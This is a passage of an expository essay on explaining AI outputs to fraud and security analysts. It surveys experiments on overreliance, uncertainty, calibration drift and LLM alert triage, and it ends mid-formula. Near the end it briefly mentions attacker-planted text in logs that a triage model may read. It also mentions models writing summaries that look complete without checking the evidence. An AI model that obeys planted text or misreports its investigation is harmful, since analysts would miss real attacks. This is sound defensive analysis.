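When an analyst can check only some of the reasons in an explanation, it matters a good deal whether the model really used the ones the analyst has to take on trust. Fok and Weld call this property, faithfulness, largely irrelevant to decisions. They are right about a maze, because a traced route is valid however the model found it.

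### The cost of checking

Readers won't check something if checking takes more effort than it seems to be worth. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall.

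In the first experiment, the highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small (10 by 10) or medium (25 by 25) ones. People can solve a small maze about as quickly as they can check a route through it, so the explanation saved them much work only in the large mazes. The team had expected a benefit in the medium mazes as well.

The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. A second experiment gave the same route in words ("left, left, up, right"), and people followed wrong advice more often than with the highlighted route, and about as often as with no explanation. In a third, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. In a fourth, people overrelied less on the advice when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent.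 A bank that judges its analysts by cases closed per hour effectively rewards them for not checking.

These results have a limitation in adversarial settings because the researchers gave every wrong route in the experiments a visible flaw. A thief tries to leave no such flaw, and an intruder can write a sentence that agrees with everything else on the screen. Easy checks protect the analyst only when they rely on information the opponent could not alter.

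### Evidence for each option instead of a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that the machine stop making recommendations. He argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one possibility, so they accept or reject it without properly considering the others. He imagines two friends with good judgement: Bluster, who always announces an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller wants software to behave like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes for which a person is accountable.

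One way to produce such evidence is to calculate how much more common a fact is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. For hypothesis h and fact x, the weight of evidence is

$$\text{woe}(h \mid x) = \log \frac{P(x \mid h)}{P(x \mid \text{not } h)}$$

A positive value supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60 per cent of thefts at a bank come from a new device, compared with 5 per cent of genuine payments. The ratio is 12 and its natural logarithm is about 2.5, so a new device is strong evidence of theft. If 10 per cent of thefts but 40 per cent of genuine payments go to an account that has been open for years, the ratio is a quarter and its logarithm is about −1.4, so an old account is evidence that the payment is genuine.

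In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) used this measure in an experiment where 302 people judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence but not the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, also without the prediction. The model was wrong on six of the 12 houses.

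| | Prediction and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence on every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true, so it penalizes confident mistakes. Showing people evidence on every option produced the best score, and they took no longer to decide. But this didn't protect them from bad evidence. In a follow-up with written answers, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to the wrong price band, and everybody chose that band.

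*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In the experiment, 375 people estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income. Those who could click a button to see evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score of five groups, 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people with no help and 0.173 for people who saw only the model's estimate. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.15). People also took longer with any form of evidence, between 52 and 57 seconds a case compared with about 41 with the estimate alone, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

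The two experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Le and colleagues showed six facts about each house, while Kornowicz showed 20 about each person and hid the evidence behind buttons. Only 63 per cent of the participants who had buttons used both every time. Neither experiment used experts. It seems sensible to show short evidence for both sides on the screen from the start, but it is still unclear whether to withhold the recommendation.

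That case gets stronger as the model gets worse. If the agreement rates that Le and colleagues measured held for a choice between two options, such as block and release, showing the recommendation would raise agreement with the model's right answers by 6.6 percentage points and with its wrong ones by 20.6. By the break-even formula, showing it would produce more correct decisions only if the model were right more than about 76 per cent of the time. The invented bank's model was right 80 per cent of the time before the thieves adapted and 50 per cent afterwards.

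### Making the reader judge first

A milder approach keeps the recommendation but delays it. Psychologists call such designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick reactions and make people think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In the first, people chose before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to ask for it. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. The AI recognized the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

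On questions where the AI was wrong, people working without it identified the right ingredient 49 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people who saw the explained suggestion at once and 27 per cent for those with a forcing design. The forcing designs therefore recovered a bit less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. Across all the questions, though, people scored 57 per cent with the forcing designs and 56 per cent with ordinary explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people less willing to follow good advice.

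The designs tied in overall accuracy because the AI was right three times in four, and at that rate the gains and losses from forcing cancelled out. If people kept the same habits while the AI got worse, the forcing designs would lead to higher overall accuracy. That is encouraging for the bank, because an opponent is trying to make the model less accurate.

Cognitive forcing designs slow people down and are often unpopular. A 30-second wait on each of 100 cases adds 50 minutes of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and Miller reports that participants liked them least. The designs also don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three of them failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations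 on psychiatric decisions about violence risk, especially among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard. A bank could reasonably reserve these designs for its largest payments.

An alert limits what any summary can achieve. A bank analyst sees a transfer only because the model scored it above 0.5, so before she reads the summary, she already knows the model flagged it. She could judge independently only if the bank mixed some unflagged transfers into her queue.

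### What comes first, and what lies within reach

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether people read an AI summary before or after customer reviews. In a preregistered experiment, 278 people rated four Amazon products from a description, again after reading either an AI summary or four customer reviews, and a third time after reading the other. The researchers edited each summary to create a favourable and an unfavourable version about the same features.

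People's attitude to a product moved about 0.9 points on a five-point scale towards a summary they read before the reviews, but about 0.4 points when they read the summary afterwards. The reviews had about the same effect whether people read them first or second. Unfavourable summaries had more effect than favourable ones, especially when the summary came first. That is worrying for fraud work, because an alert is an unfavourable summary that normally appears at the top of the screen.

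People were poor judges of how much the AI summary influenced them. They ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6 per cent of cases, but it influenced them more than the reviews did in 27 or 28 per cent. Shopping for a friend is very different from investigating fraud, and the edited summaries were more one-sided than real ones tend to be. Still, a bank can move the underlying facts above the model's conclusion at no cost.

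Readers also need easy access to those facts. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to act as fact-checkers. Each person saw eight claims, each with a language model's verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two evidence documents that opened on the same screen with a click. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the model was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation.

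The type of explanation did not detectably change how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. They used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones. They named the evidence as a basis for their decision 68 per cent of the time, more than any other source, and 64 per cent of them opened both documents for every claim. In earlier experiments where people had to follow links to other sites to see the evidence, 10 to 28 per cent did so.

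Explanations drew some attention away from the evidence. Of the people who had no explanation, 83 per cent opened all of the evidence, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups that had one. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. Others trusted a document more simply because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed the names of all the sources. An opponent who can plant a document would presumably take advantage of this by including statistics.

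### Ways of stating uncertainty

In the same experiment, the model's stated certainty swayed people. They used 63 per cent of the verdicts with high certainty and 47 per cent of those with low certainty. But the researchers had balanced the claims so that the model was right equally often in both groups. The stated certainty therefore gave no information about whether a verdict was right, and people had no way of knowing that.

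A figure deserves that kind of attention only if it is calibrated. If the bank's score of 0.82 is calibrated, "82 of the last 100 alerts like this were thefts" is more useful to the analyst than "Confidence: 82%", because she can see what the number counts and that the other 18 alerts involved honest customers.

A second method gives the reader a set of possible answers instead of one answer with a number. Conformal prediction, the best-known technique of this kind, guarantees that the set will contain the truth at least a chosen share of the time, say 90 per cent. The bank takes 99 past transfers whose outcome it knows. For each one it calculates how surprised the model was, defined as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true outcome. It ranks these values and notes the 90th smallest, q. For a new transfer, it then keeps every outcome whose surprise would be no greater than q.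 If the new transfer resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so the chance that its true outcome survives is at least 90 in 100. In general, for an error rate α,

$$P(\text{the set contains the true outcome}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If q is 0.75, the transfer that scored 0.82 keeps theft in its set because theft has a surprise of only 0.18, and "genuine" drops out because its surprise is 0.82. A transfer that scored 0.60 would keep both outcomes, which shows that the model can't rule out either one. The method is more informative when there are many possible answers, such as when identifying a ship's type. Kornowicz cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which such sets made people more accurate at classifying images.

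The guarantee applies to the average over all cases, so it can hold even when the sets miss most thefts. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 transfers are thefts. Sets that contain the correct answer for 890 of the 980 genuine payments and only 10 of the 20 thefts still meet the 90 per cent target. To avoid this, the bank would have to calculate q separately for thefts.

The oldest way to express uncertainty is in words, but people can agree on a phrase and mean different things by it. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later found that his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean anything from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets the analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, now assigns a probability range to each expression of likelihood.

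| Expression | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, theft is "very likely" at 0.82 and "likely" at 0.79, so a small change in the score can change the word. Britain uses a different scale, on which "unlikely" covers roughly 25 to 35 per cent. Printing the number beside the word avoids both problems. Looser hedges are less dependable. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI, though the effect depended on the wording.

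Directive 203 also requires analysts to distinguish likelihood from confidence, and forbids them to put the two in one sentence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence reflects the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Machine learning engineers, however, commonly use "confidence" for the model's probability, so an officer trained on the directive may misread "confidence 82%" as a statement about the quality of the evidence.

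The Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) examines how to brief senior officials on intelligence that AI helped to produce, drawing on research across British intelligence agencies and government departments. The officials' technical knowledge varied widely, and they were readier to trust a finding from AI if it was supported by a source that they could interpret and that didn't use AI. The report recommends presenting information in layers, with a main text that makes sense to someone with no technical training and details of the system's performance and limits available to those who ask. It leaves the analysts who write the assessment responsible for weighing error rates. This seems right, since a minister has neither the time nor the training to turn a false positive rate into a judgement about one event.

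### Why a calibrated figure can fail

A model's calibration is measured on past cases and holds for new ones only while they resemble the old. Thieves have good reason to change their methods so that new cases look different.

Suppose the bank checked its model last year on two groups of 1,000 transfers, all with a new payee and an unusual amount. Transfers in the first group came from a new device and scored 0.82, and 820 were thefts. Those in the second came from a known device and scored 0.30, and 300 were thefts. Both scores were therefore perfectly calibrated. This year, three quarters of the thieves in the first group switch to their victims' own phones, so 615 thefts move to the second group.

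| Transfers | Model's score | Thefts last year | Thefts this year | Actual share of thefts this year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New payee, new device, unusual amount | 0.82 | 820 of 1,000 | 205 of 385 | 53% |
| New payee, known device, unusual amount | 0.30 | 300 of 1,000 | 915 of 1,615 | 57% |

Nobody has changed the model or the summary, and the model still outputs 0.82 and 0.30, but the transfers the bank releases are now slightly riskier than the ones it holds.

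Thieves can reduce the weight of evidence by changing their behaviour. A new device was strong evidence of theft because it appeared in 60 per cent of thefts and 5 per cent of genuine payments, a ratio of 12. When thieves cut the first figure to 15 per cent, the ratio falls to 3, since the second figure depends only on honest customers. Conformal prediction also fails when thieves adapt, because its guarantee assumes that the new transfer resembles the 99 old ones.

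The bank can recalibrate, but reports of theft arrive late, and by then the thieves may have changed their methods again. A summary can at least give the date of the cases behind its figure and the record of the latest alerts, so the analyst can see when the figure no longer matches that record.

### The NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drawn up a short list of requirements that covers much of this ground. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following:

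- Explanation: the system gives evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended and when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

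Under the principle of knowledge limits, a program that identifies birds should decline to name a species when it is shown an apple or a photograph of a bird that is too blurred to identify.

The principles make a good checklist, but they leave two gaps in adversarial work. First, none of them requires that the reader be able to check the recommendation, which Fok and Weld found was possible in all the clear successes. Second, a system can detect that a case is beyond its limits only if something looks unfamiliar. A thief using the victim's own phone looks like an ordinary customer, so the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

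### The alert, rewritten

A bank might send its analyst this alert about the invented transfer:

> Our AI flagged this payment as high risk for fraud, and the recommended action is to block it. The activity strongly indicates account takeover (82% confidence). The main risk factors are a new device (0.323), a new payee (0.273) and an unusual amount (0.123).

It satisfies the first NIST principle and not much else. With a few more invented details, a better version might read:

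> A £6,000 payment to Harlow Builders is on hold. You can block it, release it, or keep it on hold and call the customer. According to the bank's records, the customer has never paid this account, the order came from a phone that someone added to the customer's profile at 21:40 last night, and the customer's largest payment in the past year was £1,900. [Each item opens the record.] The model held the payment because the payee and the phone are both new. If either were familiar, the model would have let the payment through. There are also signs that the payment may be genuine. The payee's account is at this bank too, it has been open for six years, and nobody has reported it for fraud. The model did not use this information. The best check is to ring the customer on the number we have held since 2019 and ask who the payment is for and which phone they used. The model's score is 0.82. In September,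 82 of every 100 alerts with this score were thefts, but of the 40 we resolved last week, 21 were, so the September figure is probably out of date.

The records now come before the model's assessment, because people lean towards whatever summary they read first. The word "block" now appears only as one of three options. The third option lets the analyst keep the payment on hold while she calls, so she doesn't have to guess whether to block or release it when she is unsure.

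The revised summary leaves out "highly suspicious" and "strongly indicates" because persuasive wording did not detectably improve accuracy in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. It also leaves out "account takeover" because the model estimates the chance of fraud and does not identify how the thief got in.

The Shapley values could lead the analyst to subtract one of them from the score, which gives the wrong answer. The summary replaces them with a contrast that lists both changes that would have released the payment, so she will ask about the payee as well as the phone. It keeps the amount in the records, where she may find it useful, but leaves it out of the reasons because it did not affect the decision to hold the payment.

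She can weigh the evidence that the payment may be genuine against the alert. Noting that the model did not use this evidence keeps the explanation accurate, as the third NIST principle requires, and lets her know that the score of 0.82 does not reflect the payee's history.

Only the suggested call could come close to settling the matter, and the summary makes it easy by supplying the phone number and the questions. The number must be an old one, because a thief who added a phone last night may also have changed the contact details. The questions are open because asking "Did you pay Harlow Builders £6,000?" would give an impostor the answer.

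The revised summary replaces "Confidence: 82%" with a dated count of past cases, followed by a more recent count that contradicts it. The recent count is small, and it may be too low because some victims will not have noticed their loss yet. It is still the analyst's best warning that the thieves have changed their habits.

The new version is several times as long as the old one, and participants in Kornowicz's experiment took 10 to 16 seconds longer per case when they had evidence to read. That is a short delay for a £6,000 payment. For a £40 payment, the bank could show the first two paragraphs and the track record, and leave the rest one click away.

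## What do explanations do for fraud and security analysts?

Most of the experiments behind the rewritten alert tested people who had never reviewed payments professionally. Professional analysts already know what fraud looks like in their own data, so they might benefit more from an explanation, or need one less. Two experiments tested this with fraud analysts and real orders from an online retailer.

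### Three analysts and 1,300 orders

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts 1,300 past orders to accept or decline. The retailer's model decides most orders itself and sends analysts only those with middling scores. The team drew all the orders in the experiment from this group and chose them so that half were fraudulent.

The analysts judged 200 orders from the order data alone, 200 with the model's score as well, and 900 with the score and an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features with the most weight, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. LIME, SHAP, and TreeInterpreter each produced a third of the explanations. TreeInterpreter is an attribution method for models made of decision trees.

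| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine orders declined | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

The score saved time, but when analysts saw it without an explanation, their accuracy fell from 62 to 51 per cent, barely better than chance. The drop was significant only by the loose standard the team had chosen (p = 0.08, against a threshold of 0.10). Explanations brought accuracy back up by five to nine points, but that gain was not significant even by that standard.

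The three methods often gave different reasons for the same model's decisions. LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5 per cent of their features, while SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53 per cent. One feature appeared in 89.7 per cent of LIME's explanations. Analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly, perhaps because a reason that appears on nearly every order can't help them tell orders apart. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) also found that the features analysts considered important matched LIME's slightly less well than they matched those of the other two methods.

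### The same analysts, measured in money

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same three analysts and orders they had not seen. This time 15 per cent of the orders were fraudulent, which is the real rate among those the model sends for review. Each condition had 500 orders. The analysts could also escalate an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two new conditions served as placebos. One listed features at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

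The team also measured money, because a retailer's losses depend on the size of an order and the kind of mistake. Declining a genuine order may lose the sale, which the team gave a chance of one half. It may also lose the customer, with a chance of one in ten, and the customer's future orders are worth three times the present one. The expected loss is therefore 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Letting a fraud through costs three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, pays a surcharge and may attract more thieves. A genuine order that goes through is worth 1 + 3 = 4 times its value. Writing v for the value of an order, the share of possible revenue that the analysts lose is

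$$\text{revenue lost} = \frac{0.8 \sum_{\text{genuine, declined}} v \;+\; 3 \sum_{\text{fraud, approved}} v}{4 \sum_{\text{all genuine}} v}$$

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Seconds per order | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 | 2.8% |
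| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 | 1.2% |
| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 | 1.6% |

None of the differences in revenue was significant, whichever plausible costs the team assumed. With the score, analysts were almost six points more accurate and took 28 seconds less on average. These times include ten minutes for every escalated order, so about 22 of the 28 seconds were saved because analysts escalated fewer orders and decided more themselves. Adding SHAP or TreeInterpreter explanations then slowed them by 14 to 16 seconds, with no significant gain in accuracy or revenue.

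Accuracy alone is a poor measure of performance here. Approving every order would have been correct 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if frauds and genuine orders had the same average value, it would have lost 0.15 × 3 ÷ (0.85 × 4), or about 13 per cent of revenue. LIME had the highest accuracy in the table and also the highest loss, though the higher loss may be due to chance.

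The analysts' confidence was no better a guide to how well they decided. They said they were sure of their decision on 12 per cent of orders with the data alone, 24 per cent with the score, and between 27 and 36 per cent with a genuine explanation. They also rated the placebo explanations as poor, yet decided about as well with them as with the genuine ones.

### Why the two experiments disagree

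The score made analysts less accurate in the first experiment and more accurate in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute this difference to changes in the experimental design, mainly in the share of orders that were fraudulent. Analysts who expect about one order in seven to be fraudulent approve most of what they see, which lowers their measured accuracy when half the orders are fraudulent.

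The figures from the first experiment partly support that explanation. If 15 per cent of the orders had been fraudulent, and the analysts had caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of genuine orders, their accuracy would have been about 77 per cent with the data alone, 72 per cent with the score, and between 78 and 81 per cent with an explanation. Accuracy would no longer have been highest with the data alone, but it would still have been lowest with the score, so the share of fraud can't be the only reason. The option to escalate may have mattered, and so may chance, since some conditions had only 200 orders.

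The two teams disagree more about scores than about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues say it was not. Neither experiment found that analysts reliably made better decisions when they got reasons as well as a score, which is close to the average result for lay people. Both teams included researchers from Feedzai, which sells fraud detection software, so they had little incentive to understate the benefits of explanations.

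Only three analysts took part, although they were the partner organisation's entire fraud staff. In both experiments they saw the data first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the differences. They also got no feedback, whereas at work they regularly hear about their mistakes. The orders all came from the range where the model is least certain, so its explanations may have added little.

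The analysts' suggestions fit the idea that reasons should be easy to check. In interviews afterwards, they asked for explanations they could verify against other data, a record of how accurate each explanation had been on earlier orders, and the important facts in one window so they would not have to scroll. One analyst ignored the explanations when they made no sense, and worked faster as a result.

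### When almost every alert is false

Real attacks are much rarer among security alerts than real frauds are among fraud alerts. A large organisation usually has a security operations centre, a team that monitors its computers and network. Software raises the alerts, and a junior analyst triages them by searching the logs for context on each one, then closing it or passing it to a more experienced colleague.

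In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from more than four years at a US supercomputing centre. The centre's software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and its security team had nine members. If they split the quietest day's alerts equally, each member would have about 11 seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift. Since 2020 the centre has handled some of the alerts automatically.

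Only about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. At least 27 per cent were for attacks that had failed. Another 49 per cent were benign triggers, in which the software correctly detects what its rule describes but the cause is innocent. For example, an organisation may knowingly keep a machine on an outdated version of Java because an old system needs it. *CORTEX* (2025) cites estimates of false alarms that range from 40–45 per cent of alerts in industry reports to nearly 99 per cent in academic research. Part of that gap may depend on whether people count benign triggers as false.

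A very good detector can still produce a queue like this. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the reasons in 2000. Imagine a small network with 100,000 events a day, of which two are attacks. A detector catches both attacks and raises a false alarm on only one innocent event in 1,000. That makes about 100 false alarms and two true ones, so an alarm is real only 2 per cent of the time, even though the detector is right about 99.9 per cent of events. In general, with I for an attack and A for an alarm,

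$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\text{not } I)\,P(A \mid \text{not } I)}$$

| Innocent events that raise an alarm | False alarms a day | Alarms that are real, if the detector catches every attack | Alarms that are real, if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |

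Catching more attacks barely changes the result. Innocent events are so much more common that the false alarm rate decides nearly everything.

From research in power stations and factories, Axelsson expected most operators to stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier study in which people practised on simulated alarms and then took a test where 32 per cent were real. Those who had practised with 52 per cent real alarms caught more threats, and mistook fewer false alarms for real ones, than those who had practised with 12 per cent. Long exposure to false alarms seems to make people worse at recognizing real ones. Attackers can exploit this, and Axelsson repeats the old advice that the time to defeat a burglar alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used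 to false alarms.

Because real attacks are rare, a good explanation mostly helps the analyst dismiss false alarms quickly. Suppose an explanation instead makes the analyst ten percentage points more likely to escalate any alert, whether true or false. Among the 102 alarms in the example, it adds ten wasted investigations and catches 0.2 more attacks on average, or 50 wasted investigations for each additional attack caught. However, an explanation that makes alerts easier to dismiss also helps an attacker whose activity resembles a false alarm.

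Some attacks raise no alert. The network monitoring could not detect four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues compared with the alerts.

### What security practitioners ask for

Researchers who design explanations for security work rarely test them on the people who would use them. Nadeem and colleagues classified 75 studies and found that 58 per cent were meant to help users make decisions. Only 14 per cent of the literature they reviewed included a user study, and the median number of participants was eight. Some of the tools would add to an analyst's work. With one, analysts were meant to explore the paths through about 100 decision trees. Another only plotted errors and listed the strangest events, yet it could take a full day to get used to.

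In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues asked 18 practitioners, including analysts, engineers, developers, researchers and managers, what they wanted from explanations. The interviewers described four kinds: the most important features, the model's confidence, similar past cases, and the history of the file or address. At first, between 14 and 16 of the 18 practitioners said each kind would help.

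People's enthusiasm for explanations depended on what they wanted to do. A list of important features can help a developer check that a model has learned something sensible. An analyst investigating an alert also needs to know what happened on the network and how to respond, and the list gives little information about either. One manager compared a typical machine learning alert to a car's "check engine light", which signals a problem without identifying it.

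An attack that Yang and colleagues reconstructed shows the difference. At 03:42 one day in November 2021, an attacker got into one of the supercomputing centre's servers through a badly configured database. Two minutes later the attacker downloaded three files to the server, then used it to scan other networks and guess passwords. The monitoring software raised about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them for login attempts on web servers elsewhere. For any one of these, a feature attribution might give the most weight to the number of attempts. That would be accurate, but the analyst could already see it from the alert.

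She would learn more from the things analysts look for when they investigate:

- The matching rule tells her what kind of behaviour set off the alert, here repeated web logins.
- The log line shows which machine made the attempts, when, and against whom.
- The related events connect the logins with the 03:42 database connection and the downloads, which turns 1,100 alerts into one incident.
- The next step is to cut the server off from the network, as the centre's analysts did.

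None of these explanations is foolproof. Practitioners generally found a rule easier to trace than a model's output, but rules get complicated, and the person reading an alert often didn't write the rule behind it. One manager said people's first reaction is to find the rule's author and ask. Practitioners wanted similar cases to come from their own network and the recent past, because attackers' methods change within months. They were wary of suggested actions because a wrong one could make an incident worse, and many teams already have playbooks (lists of approved responses).

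The group disagreed about confidence scores. Some wanted them for setting policy, such as having a person investigate anything that scored below 70 per cent. One researcher said that security people get nervous at a figure like 72 per cent because they need to be either right or wrong. Nobody said that a confidence score would help them understand an attack.

Practitioners worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, but they were thinking of explanations that are wrong by accident. Only four of the 18 interviewed named resistance to deliberate attack as a factor in choosing a tool, far fewer than mentioned correct results or ease of use. The interviews record opinions, and the fraud analysts' opinions of their explanations did not predict how well they decided. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what analysts look for than of what would make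 analysts more accurate.

### Language models that triage alerts

A language model can look up the rule, search the logs, collect the related events and write a short account of them. *CORTEX* splits this work among several models, or agents. One decides what kind of investigation the alert needs, others query the logs and databases of known threats, and the last combines the evidence into a decision. A written account is much closer to what practitioners ask for than a list of weights, as long as it is correct.

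*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) measured how often models reach the right verdict. On one set of 100 alerts, half of them real attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5 recognized 48 of the 50 attacks and all 50 false alarms. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet recognized all 50 attacks and 46 of the false alarms. On a second set, Claude recognized four of five attacks and 27 of 30 false alarms.

These scores look less impressive at a realistic rate of attacks. On a quiet day at the supercomputing centre, two or three of the 24,000 alerts would relate to a successful attack. If Claude misjudged 8 per cent of the rest, as it did in the first set, it would escalate about 1,900 false alarms. This would cut the analysts' queue by more than nine tenths, but only about one in 800 of the remaining alerts would relate to a successful attack.

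GPT-5's perfect score on the 50 false alarms could also be partly luck. A model that wrongly escalates almost 6 per cent of false alarms would still get all 50 right about one time in 20, and it would escalate some 1,400 false alarms a day. Newer models may do better, but even a 1 per cent error rate would produce 240 a day.

Missed attacks are rarer but do more harm. An analyst can still notice something the model overlooked if it only writes a summary, but not if it closes alerts by itself, because then nobody reads the ones it wrongly dismisses.

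The test was also easier than an analyst's job in one respect, because it gave the model a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a harder test called ALERT-BENCH, in which a model starts with a single alert and has to search a working log system for evidence. A model that searches can write a summary that seems complete without ever opening the log that matters. The model may also read text that an attacker has planted in the logs.

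A model's accuracy doesn't show how much time it saves an analyst. Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that they investigate before acting on an alert, whichever tool raised it. The model therefore saves the time it cuts from that investigation, minus the time the analyst spends checking its explanation. In the second fraud experiment, the explanations took more time to read than they saved. A language model's explanation could do better because it replaces searches the analyst would otherwise make, but only if each statement links to the log line that supports it.

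## How can we tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

An analyst can use a linked log line to confirm that an event happened, but not to find out whether that event made the model raise the alert. She needs a faithful explanation for that. An explanation can be convincing, or correct about the world, without being faithful to the model.

Suppose the summary of the invented transfer reads: "The model held this payment because it is more than three times the customer's largest in the past year." Most analysts would find that convincing, and the comparison is correct. But the model would have held the payment even if the amount had been ordinary, so the sentence gives the wrong reason.

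Suppose that the "new" phone is the customer's old one, which the bank's system listed as new after a repair. The explanation "The model held the payment because the payee and the phone are both new" is then false about the phone but faithful to the model, which received that input and responded to it. The analyst can discover the mistake about the phone by calling the customer, but somebody has to test the model to discover that the amount made no difference.

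Faithful explanations can also be unconvincing. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on a quirk of the data, words in the message headers such as "Posting". An explanation that listed religious words would have looked more sensible but hidden the problem.

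### How LIME describes one decision

LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, fits a simple formula to the classifier's scores for altered copies of one case. It chooses the formula g that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl[f(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2$$

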